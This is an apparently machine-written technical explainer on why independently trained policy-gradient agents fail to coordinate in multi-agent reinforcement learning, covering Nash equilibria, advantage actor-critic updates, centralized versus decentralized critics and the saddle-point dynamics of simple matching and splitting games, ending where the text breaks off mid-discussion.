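# Why independently trained policy-gradient agents can fail to coordinate, and what advantage actor-critic training guarantees

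## Agents, returns and equilibria in a shared environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behavior to make high rewards more likely. Policy-gradient methods, of which advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard example, do this by changing the probabilities of the agent's actions in small steps. Most of the theory behind these methods assumes a single learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, and the reward for an agent's action depends on what the others do.

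Suppose two agents stand on the same side of a wall with two doors, which are equally wide and equally far away. Each door admits one agent at a time, and the agents choose simultaneously without communicating. Both get through if they pick different doors, but if they pick the same one, they collide and neither does. Agents fail to coordinate here when their actions are each reasonable but don't work together. An agent that always takes the left door succeeds every time with a partner that always takes the right one and fails every time with a partner that also goes left, so inspecting one agent alone will not reveal the fault.

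Robots and autonomous vehicles face versions of this problem, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) turns several into test tasks. In one, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and must swap places in as few turns as possible. Some tiles hold only one agent, and if both try to enter the same narrow tile, neither moves. The agents must take different roles, but their positions mirror each other and the rules do not assign the roles. A symmetric choice is one like this, in which the rules do not distinguish between the options but the agents' choices must be compatible.

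### States, policies and returns

The usual formal model is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, the probabilities of moving between states, and a distribution over starting states. A state describes the environment at one moment, for instance where each agent stands. At every step, each agent observes the state and picks an action. Their combined choice, called the joint action, determines everyone's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning, when there is only one agent, and to a table of payoffs when there is only one state and one step. In many applications, agents see only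 part of the state, so each must act on the history of its own observations.

A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$u_i = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_i^t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

The joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ consists of all the agents' policies, and $U_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected return under it. Because this return depends on every agent's policy, we can evaluate one agent's policy only after specifying the others'.

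When agents act separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, $\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_j \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$. This limits the joint policies they can follow. For example, a single coin toss could send the first agent left and the second right on heads, and swap them on tails, so that they never collide. If each agent instead tosses its own coin to choose a side, they collide half the time.

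In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward. The door problem is a common-reward game if both agents get 1 for a clean passage and 0 for a collision. Common-reward games are the simplest kind of Markov potential game, a wider class for which there are useful convergence results. They are also well suited to studying coordination failure, because no agent can gain at another's expense and so rivalry cannot explain a failure.

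### Nash equilibrium, and why it promises little

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. Writing $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, the condition is

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

A joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent can get a higher return by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. We can check this for each agent by computing its best response to the others' fixed policies and comparing the return with that of its current policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game played once with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, and later work extended the result to stochastic games.

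An equilibrium can be bad because the condition covers only changes by one agent at a time. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, give a two-agent example. Both agents receive $x$ if they both choose their first action, a smaller positive amount $y$ if they both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Choosing the second action together is an equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone drops from $y$ to 0, but both would gain by switching together. Where interests conflict, there may be no good equilibrium. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Albrecht and colleagues use, the only equilibrium gives each agent −3, while mutual cooperation would give each −1.

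Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, note that an optimal joint policy in a common-reward game is always an equilibrium, because no agent can increase the shared return by deviating from it. A best equilibrium therefore exists, but the game may also have worse ones.

There may also be several best equilibria. If $x = y$ in Claus and Boutilier's example, the two equilibria are equally good and neither agent has a reason to favor one. More generally, if renaming the options for everyone leaves the rules unchanged, then renaming them in one equilibrium gives another equilibrium with the same returns.

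Having many optimal equilibria is not a problem by itself. Matignon and colleagues use the term "Pareto-selection problem" only for optimal equilibria that are incompatible, meaning that the return drops if one agent plays its part from one equilibrium while the rest play theirs from another. In their example, two agents each choose among three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$. They earn 10 if both choose $a$ or both choose $c$, and $k$ if one chooses $a$ and the other $c$. If $k$ is below 10, the agents must coordinate on either $a$ or $c$ to earn 10. If $k$ is 10, there are four optimal equilibria instead of two, but the problem disappears because every combination of $a$ and $c$ earns 10.

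A convention is one of several equally good ways for agents to coordinate their choices. Designers can impose one, as traffic law does by setting which side of the road to drive on, or let the agents learn one by interacting. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) surveyed both approaches.

### The matching game and the splitting game

Two small common-reward games show the difficulty in its simplest form. Each game lasts one step, in which two agents each choose A or B. The number in each cell is the reward that both agents receive.

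In the matching game they earn 1 by picking the same option:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 0 | 1 |

In the splitting game, which is the door problem, they earn 1 by picking different ones:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 1 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 picks A and $q$ the probability that agent 2 does. In the matching game the expected return is

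$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-q) + p(2q-1).$$

Agent 1 does best with $p = 1$ when $q > 1/2$ and with $p = 0$ when $q < 1/2$. At $q = 1/2$ the term containing $p$ vanishes, so agent 1's return is 1/2 whatever it does. The same holds for agent 2 with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. The matching game therefore has three equilibria: both agents always pick A, both always pick B, or both randomize evenly. The return is 1 in the first two and 1/2 in the third.

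In the splitting game the expected return is $q + p(1-2q)$, and the same reasoning gives three equilibria. In two of them, one agent always picks A and the other always picks B, for a return of 1. In the third, both agents choose between A and B with equal probability, for a return of 1/2. This third case is an equilibrium only because an agent cannot change its return alone when its partner chooses evenly.

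Renaming A and B for agent 2 alone turns one game into the other, so for two agents with separate policies they pose the same problem. They come apart when the agents are copies. Two copies of a policy that always picks A score 1 in the matching game and 0 in the splitting game. A position paper, *Position* (2026), treats the general case, in which identical agents must spread out and nothing in their observations tells them apart. Their only symmetric equilibrium is to choose uniformly at random, and an agent then collides with at least one of the others with probability

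$$1 - (1 - 1/N)^{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. For two agents this is 1/2, as in the splitting game, and it climbs towards about 0.63 as the group grows. Giving each agent an identity number or a fixed role removes the problem as long as the best assignment never changes.

### Learning separately, learning together

In independent learning each agent updates only its own policy, from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. From agent $i$'s side, the probability of reaching state $s'$ is

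$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $T$ holds the environment's actual transition probabilities and $a_{-i}$ the other agents' actions. The partners' policies sit inside the formula. When a partner learns, $T_i$ changes even though $T$ does not, and agent $i$ faces what looks like an environment with drifting rules. Convergence proofs for a single learner generally rule such drift out.

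The standard contrast between independent learners and agents that take account of one another comes from Claus and Boutilier. Their agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. An independent learner estimated values for its own two actions. A joint-action learner also saw its partner's actions, so it estimated a value for each of the four joint actions and weighted these by how often the partner had chosen each option so far. In a matching game with a reward of 10, both kinds came to favor the actions with higher estimates as exploration faded. The independent learners coordinated quickly, and over 100 trials they reached each of the two good equilibria about half the time. The joint-action learners did only somewhat better. A joint-action learner still has to choose its own action, and averaging over the partner's likely choices gives it nearly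 the same values as an independent learner, so seeing the partner's moves gives it no reason to prefer one equilibrium over the other.

Joint control goes further and replaces the separate policies with a single policy that picks everyone's action. In the splitting game, a joint controller has four options, two of which give a reward of 1, and it can settle on either. In common-reward games, this reduces the problem to single-agent learning, so the single-agent guarantees apply. One obstacle is that the number of joint actions grows quickly. With six actions each, three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. The controller also needs a communication channel to gather observations and send commands, which cars from different makers, for example, may not have.

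Independence can even be an advantage. Albrecht and colleagues compared independent and central Q-learning on an 11-by-11 grid where two agents had to collect two items, one of which required both agents. The independent learners improved faster because each explored 6 actions per state, while the central learner explored 36. Both methods ended at the optimal joint policy. Unlike the two-door task, this one offered some natural basis for dividing the work, because it had one fixed starting position and the agents were at different distances from the items.

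Centralized training with decentralized execution lies between these approaches. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including other agents' observations or the full state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. A common design gives the shared information to the value estimator, which is not needed after training.

A2C can be used in any of these arrangements. It trains a policy, the actor, together with a value estimate, the critic, and uses the critic to estimate whether an action turned out better than the policy's average in that state. In independent A2C, every agent has its own actor and critic. When Albrecht and colleagues ran it on a larger, randomized version of the collecting task, two agents learned to gather everything, while three agents with three items gathered about half. Independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO) is similar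 but limits how far each update can move the policy, and it is the usual baseline today. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) describes it as one of the simplest ways to extend policy gradients to several agents. A2C is still in use. The experiments in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) include A2C agents that at first moved towards cooperating and then, with some random seeds, fell back into mutual defection.

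### Four separate questions

Claus and Boutilier asked in 1998 whether reinforcement learning is guaranteed to converge with several agents, and whether it converges to optimal equilibria. For policy-gradient agents it helps to add one question before these and one after:

1. Is the gradient estimate right? Each agent computes from sampled experience a direction in which to change its policy. The estimate is right if, on average, it points along the true slope of that agent's own expected return while the other policies stay as they are.
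2. Does learning converge? All the policies move at once, so the joint policy might settle down or might keep moving, even if every agent has a perfect estimate of its own slope.
3. Is the outcome good? Two agents that randomize evenly in the splitting game are at an equilibrium and earn 1/2, when 1 is available.
4. Are the trained agents compatible with new partners? Two pairs may each have learned to split perfectly at the doors, one with agent 1 on the left and the other with agent 1 on the right. Exchanging partners between the pairs, a test known as cross-play, can then produce a collision every time. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general hazard as overfitting to the other agents' policies.

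## What an advantage actor-critic update estimates

An A2C update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average. If the critic is accurate, the updates on average follow the gradient of the agent's own expected return.

### One update, step by step

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an asynchronous form of the method, called A3C. Several copies of one agent act in separate copies of the environment, and each sends its updates without waiting for the others. A2C is the synchronous version, in which all copies act for the same number of steps and the algorithm makes one update from the combined data. Both versions are still single-agent learning because no two copies of the agent share an environment.

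The agent has a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and a critic $V_\phi$ with weights $\phi$. The critic estimates the return the policy will earn from a given state.

1. Collect a batch. The agent follows its current policy for a fixed number of steps in every copy of the environment, and the algorithm records the states, actions and rewards. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, give five steps as the standard number for A2C.

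2. Estimate advantages. For each recorded action, the algorithm adds up the next $n$ rewards, adds the critic's estimate of everything after them, and subtracts the critic's estimate for the state where the action took place:

$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V_\phi(s_{t+n}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

The last action in a batch gets a one-step estimate, the action before it a two-step estimate, and so on back to the first action. If the episode ends within the batch, the term $V_\phi(s_{t+n})$ drops out.

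3. Update the actor. The weights $\theta$ take one step in the direction

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} \Big[ \hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \beta \, \nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big],$$

 where $B$ is the batch. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ points towards weights that make action $a_t$ more likely, so a positive advantage estimate raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

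4. Update the critic. The weights $\phi$ take a step that reduces the squared difference between $V_\phi(s_t)$ and the return estimated in step 2, which is the same sum without the final subtraction.

The algorithm then discards the batch and collects a new one, because the old data came from a policy that has since changed.

The second term in the actor's update is the entropy bonus. The entropy $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is largest when all actions are equally likely, and the entropy coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. Mnih and colleagues found that the bonus improved exploration by keeping policies from becoming deterministic too early. When $\beta$ is above zero, the agent is trained to increase the return plus the weighted entropy. A large $\beta$ can affect how well agents from separate runs work together.

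Many implementations replace the estimate in step 2 with generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyzed. It starts from the one-step error $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$ and adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

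At $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step error remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel and the sum becomes the observed return minus $V_\phi(s_t)$. A2C's estimate uses $\lambda = 1$ and cuts off the sum at the end of the batch.

In independent A2C, each agent runs this procedure separately, with its own weights $\theta_i$ and $\phi_i$ and its observations in place of the state. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a baseline with five-step returns and four copies of the environment. Each agent's entropy bonus covered only its own policy.

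### How IPPO differs

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) reuses each batch for several passes of updates. By the second pass the policy has moved, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ between the action's current probability and its probability when the agent collected the data. It then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big).$$

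With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more likely than before, and a bad action stops once it is 20% less likely.

On PPO's first pass over a full batch, the probability ratio between the new and old policies is 1, so clipping has no effect. Huang and colleagues showed that the gradient is then exactly A2C's. They also matched the remaining settings: the optimizer, the number of steps, the advantage estimate, advantage normalization, and critic clipping. After 3,000 training steps on a pole-balancing task, the two methods produced the same network. The first PPO step on a batch therefore estimates the same gradient as an A2C step, but PPO changes how far the policy moves on that batch.

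In IPPO, each agent clips its own probability ratio. This doesn't cap the change in the joint policy: if five agents each make an action 20% more likely, the combination becomes about 2.5 times as likely. Clipping still matters a great deal in practice. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) removed it from both the policy and the critic, which left a variant of independent actor-critic. It performed poorly on all six battle maps they studied, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up the difference. They suggest that clipping prevents occasional destructive updates when the other agents are changing.

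### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged

Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The policy gradient theorem says that the slope of the expected return is, up to a constant, the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the states and actions the policy produces. A2C uses the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ instead, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average return from that state. The subtraction is harmless because any quantity $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action contributes nothing on average:

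$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first equality uses $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and the second holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Such a quantity, called a baseline, changes the individual samples without changing their mean, so a good choice can reduce noise.

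In the matching game, suppose the partner picks A 70% of the time and the agent picks A half the time. Picking A then earns the agent 0.7 on average and picking B earns 0.3, so its overall average is 0.5. The advantages are therefore +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B.

Suppose also that the agent stores an adjustable number, called a logit, for each action and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a) = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_{a'} e^{\theta_{a'}}$. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient for this kind of policy. In a one-step game, the gradient for each logit is the action's probability times its advantage, so the gradient for A's logit is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$.

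A single round of play gives a noisy estimate of that 0.1. The estimate is the reward minus any baseline, multiplied by +0.5 if the agent picked A or −0.5 if it picked B.

| Agent | Partner | Probability | Reward | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A | B | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B | A | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | B | 0.15 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
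| Mean | | | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | | | | 0.115 | 0.0525 |

The baseline cuts the variance by more than half, but a poor baseline can raise it. For example, subtracting 2 instead of 0.5 keeps the mean at 0.1 but gives a variance of 0.615.

### How an inaccurate critic brings bias back

The critic appears twice in the advantage estimate. The term $-V_\phi(s_t)$ is a baseline, so errors in it add noise at worst. The term $\gamma^n V_\phi(s_{t+n})$ estimates the rewards that the agent has not yet collected, which is called bootstrapping. The state the agent reaches after $n$ steps depends on its action, so the argument for baselines does not apply to this term.

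Suppose going left leads to a state worth 1.0 and going right to one worth 0.8, with no reward on the way and no discounting. If the critic values the two states at 0.7 and 0.9, a one-step estimate favors going right. Collecting more data with the same critic makes the estimate more precise but leaves it wrong. Schulman and colleagues warn that such bias can stop an algorithm from converging, or lead it to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

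Longer estimates rely less on the critic. Using the full observed return ($\lambda = 1$ with complete episodes) gives an unbiased estimate of the discounted gradient no matter how inaccurate the critic is, but it includes the noise of every later reward. Shorter estimates are less noisy but more affected by the critic's errors. A2C's five-step batches usually end before the episode does, so ordinary A2C bootstraps.

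The critic's estimates are harder to keep accurate when partners are also learning. They come from past play, so they go out of date when a partner's policy changes. In the matching game, an outdated critic is only a poor baseline because the game ends after one step.

### An average over what partners do now

In the example, the 0.7 and 0.3 came from the partner's policy, and the same is true in general. Let $Q_i^\pi(s, a_i, a_{-i})$ be agent $i$'s expected return when it takes $a_i$, the others take $a_{-i}$, and everyone follows their current policies afterwards. The agents choose separately, so the value of agent $i$'s own action is

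$$Q_i^\pi(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big] \, Q_i^\pi(s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

and its advantage is

$$A_i^\pi(s, a_i) = Q_i^\pi(s, a_i) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid s)\, Q_i^\pi(s, a').$$

The average depends on the partners' policies in two ways. They weight the partners' possible current actions, and they affect what happens later in the episode, which is already part of $Q_i^\pi(s, a_i, a_{-i})$. When agents see only part of the state, the average also runs over what the partners may have observed.

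For the matching game, with $p$ and $q$ the two agents' probabilities of picking A, the advantage of A for agent 1 is $(1-p)(2q-1)$ and the gradient on its logit is

$$p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

The sign of the update depends only on the partner. At $q = 0.7$ the update pushes agent 1 towards A, at $q = 0.3$ it pushes equally strongly towards B, and at $q = 0.5$ it is zero. A and B are equally good under the game's rules, so the −0.2 for B reflects only how the partner currently plays.

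The gradient treats the partners' policies as fixed, so it leaves out how they would respond to a change in the agent's policy. An action that would earn a high return once the partners had adapted to it gets no credit for that return. The gradient must also be estimated from finitely many joint actions, and Corrado and Hanna showed that an unlucky sample can reverse the estimate's direction.

### What is proved for a single learner

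The theorems that actor-critic methods converge apply to one agent in a fixed Markov decision process. In an early proof by Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999), the actor learns more and more slowly relative to the critic. As Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, the policy is then almost fixed relative to the critic, so the critic has nearly finished evaluating it before it changes. The actor can then follow something close to the true gradient. In general, this kind of argument shows convergence only to a policy where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy.

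A stronger result holds for softmax policies with a separate logit for every state and action. Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy, even though the return is not a concave function of the logits and gradient ascent can get stuck on such functions. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) states the result for a constant learning rate of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* added that, if every state has some chance of being the starting state, the gap to the optimum after $t$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

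These proofs assume exact gradients, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) notes, but A2C estimates them from samples. Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* describes environments where even getting within a constant distance of the optimum takes exponential time or worse, because the gradient for an action is tiny when the policy almost never takes it.

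Recent work covers sampled gradients with an actor and critic that learn at similar speeds, as they usually do in practice. Kumar and colleagues proved that a softmax actor-critic can come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal return using on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many samples. No algorithm can improve on this order. Their actor update is standard, but the critic reduces noise with a form of momentum and a buffer of recent experience. They assume finitely many states and actions, enough exploration for the critic to learn the value of any fixed policy, and a nonzero chance of starting in every state.

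Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, reached the same order, up to logarithmic factors. Their exploration condition is much weaker, since it requires only that some policy can get from any state to any other. Their algorithm is further from A2C, because its critic learns from data that a separate, fixed policy collects and its actor uses a different update rule. According to *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025), separating the two speeds still has a benefit, because the version with similar speeds lacks a guarantee of remaining stable with probability 1.

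The environment is no longer fixed when other agents are also learning. If the partner in the matching game goes from choosing A 70% of the time to 40%, the expected reward for choosing A falls from 0.7 to 0.4, even though the rules are the same. The argument from separate speeds also fails, because slowing an agent's own actor doesn't slow its partners' actors.

If the partners stopped learning, the single-agent theorems would apply again, but they would guarantee only a best response to the partners' final policies. In the matching game, the best response to a partner that always chooses each action with equal probability earns a return of 1/2.

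### Does a critic with everyone's actions fix coordination?

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced MADDPG in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. It gives each agent a critic that takes all the agents' actions as input during training. They did this because each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the joint action, so for a critic given both, they stay the same as the policies change.

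They were also concerned about noise. If $N$ agents earn a reward only when all of them pick one particular action, and each picks it half the time, a single round gives a useful gradient with probability $0.5^N$. (Their statement of the example rewards any matching choice, but then the true gradient at even odds is zero.)

COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses one central critic for a whole team. To judge an agent's action, it takes that action's estimated value and subtracts the average value of the actions the agent could have taken, holding the partners' actions fixed. This baseline does not depend on the action the agent took, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

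A critic of this kind can learn the value of every joint action, including the best one, so it is natural to expect that it would help the agents find it. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved otherwise. For agents that act separately, a centralized critic and a decentralized critic produce the same gradient on average. Writing $h_i$ for agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, and $h$ and $a$ for the joint history and joint action, the central argument is one line:

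$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(h, a)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i]\; \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

Agent $i$'s policy depends only on its own history, so $\nabla \log \pi_i$ is the same whatever the partners saw and did. The inner average on the right is the value that a decentralized critic learns. The averaging over partners therefore happens while the critic learns if the critic is decentralized, and while the actor learns if it is centralized.

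We can check this on the matching game when the partner picks A in 70% of rounds. A centralized critic learns that matching is worth 1 and mismatching 0. When the agent picks A, the critic returns 1 in 70% of rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. With a baseline of 0.5, the gradient estimates match the last column of the table above. They are 0.25 in 70% of rounds and −0.25 in 30%, with a mean of 0.1.

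A decentralized critic that estimates the value of the agent's own actions learns 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so every round gives an estimate of exactly 0.1. The centralized critic gives the same mean but more noise. Lyu and colleagues proved that, in general, the variance of the gradient with a centralized critic is at least as large as with a decentralized one. This comparison covers critics that estimate action values. Standard A2C's critic estimates only state values and relies on sampled rewards for the rest of the advantage estimate, so in this one-step game it has the same noise as the centralized critic.

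The equality requires both critics to have converged to the true values for the current policies, which Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic. Both critics must also take histories as input, and the 2021 proof assumes that these histories have limited length and that every agent has the same form of policy. In practice, a centralized critic is often easier to train, because its targets don't vary with actions missing from its input. Choosing a decentralized critic over a centralized one means accepting more bias in exchange for less noise.

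Many centralized critics use the true state instead of histories, which can break the equality. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such critics can give a biased gradient when agents see only part of the state. These critics undervalue gathering information because their input already includes what is hidden from the agents. Giving the critic both the state and the histories removes the bias.

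The experiments in the 2021 paper fit the theory. One used the Climb Game, from Claus and Boutilier, in which two agents earn 11 if both pick their first action but lose 30 if one picks the first and the other the second. Against a partner that chooses at random, the first action averages about −6.3, and the third and safest action looks best to both agents. In 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on the third action, for a reward of 5. A central controller that chose both actions always reached the reward of 11. Similarly, when two agents had to push a heavy box together, with either critic they chose the nearby goal, worth 10, over the distant one, worth 100.

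In other tasks the extra noise hurt performance. In one, two agents had to open the door that hid a treasure and avoid the one that hid a tiger, and they could listen for clues first. Agents with a centralized critic learned to both open the same door without listening. This avoided the worst penalty but gave up the best reward, and agents with decentralized critics did better. When the agents had to catch a moving target together, those with a centralized critic fell behind as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12. On most of the other benchmarks, including StarCraft battles, the two kinds of critic performed about equally.

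Results for PPO support the same conclusion. MAPPO is a version of PPO in which the critic uses the full state or all the agents' observations. On three hard StarCraft maps, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found median win rates of 80%, 60% and 90% for IPPO, compared with published MAPPO results of 0%, 9% and 80%. These results show that agents can do well without a centralized critic, but they are weaker evidence about coordination. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that these battles lack the traps found in games like the Climb Game, perhaps because the agents can coordinate in a series of easier steps instead of all at once.

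## How simultaneous learners settle a choice between equal options

In the matching and splitting games, policy-gradient agents usually end up committed to either A or B. The two options are equally good, so the learning process must determine which one.

### The even mixture is a saddle point

Give each agent a single logit, $x$ for agent 1 and $y$ for agent 2, so that they pick A with probabilities

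$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}.$$

A logit of zero means even odds, and a positive logit means that the agent leans towards A. Suppose both agents follow the exact gradient of their return in very small steps. In the matching game the logits then move at

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = q(1-q)(2p-1),$$

and in the splitting game at

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

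One unit of time corresponds to 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. If each action had its own logit, the gap between an agent's two logits would change twice as fast.

All these rates are zero when both agents choose evenly. To see what happens close to that point, note that for small logits $p(1-p)$ is about $1/4$ and $2q-1$ is about $y/2$. In the matching game this gives $dx/dt \approx y/8$ and $dy/dt \approx x/8$. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

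$$\frac{d(x+y)}{dt} \approx \frac{x+y}{8}, \qquad \frac{d(x-y)}{dt} \approx -\frac{x-y}{8}.$$

If both agents lean slightly towards the same option, the lean grows exponentially at rate 1/8, while any difference between their leanings shrinks at the same rate. In the splitting game the signs are reversed, so differences grow and common leanings shrink. The even mixture is therefore a saddle point in both games, meaning that small deviations grow in one direction and shrink in another.

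The same method works for larger games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) combines the agents' gradients into one vector field, which is zero at any equilibrium where the agents randomize over all their actions. The field's matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how the agents' policies move near such an equilibrium. In the matching game, the Jacobian's eigenvalues at the even mixture are 1/8 and −1/8.

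The agents leave the saddle slowly. Suppose both logits in the matching game start at 0.01, so each agent picks A 50.25% of the time. The logits reach 0.25, which is a 56% chance of picking A, after about $8 \ln 25 \approx 26$ time units. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 2,600 updates, during which the return rises only from 0.500 to 0.508. In the exact solution, the agents need another 26 units to reach 90% and about 100 more to reach 99%, because the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. A flat learning curve can therefore mean the agents have just begun to settle the choice.

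If the gradients are exact, the starting point determines the outcome. In the matching game, agents that start with $p + q > 1$ end up at A, and those that start with $p + q < 1$ end up at B. For example, with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, both agents eventually choose A, although agent 2 starts out more likely to choose B. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning reaches it. In the splitting game, the boundary between the two basins is the line $p = q$, and the agent that starts out more likely to pick A gets A.

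### What breaks the tie

Random initial weights almost always place the agents slightly to one side of the boundary. If they start exactly on it, exact gradients take them to the even mixture and leave them there. But A2C estimates its gradients from sampled actions, and the sampling noise pushes the agents off the boundary.

Suppose two agents play one round of the splitting game at even odds, with a baseline of 1/2 and a learning rate of 0.04. If agent 1 picks A and agent 2 picks B, they earn 1, which is 1/2 above the baseline. Agent 1's logit for A rises by 0.01 and agent 2's falls by 0.01, so each becomes more likely to repeat its choice. If both pick A, they earn 0 and both logits fall by 0.01, so the gap between them doesn't change. Later rounds can cancel the early ones, so at first the gap mostly wanders at random. Once it is large enough, the expected gradient outweighs the randomness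 and widens it.

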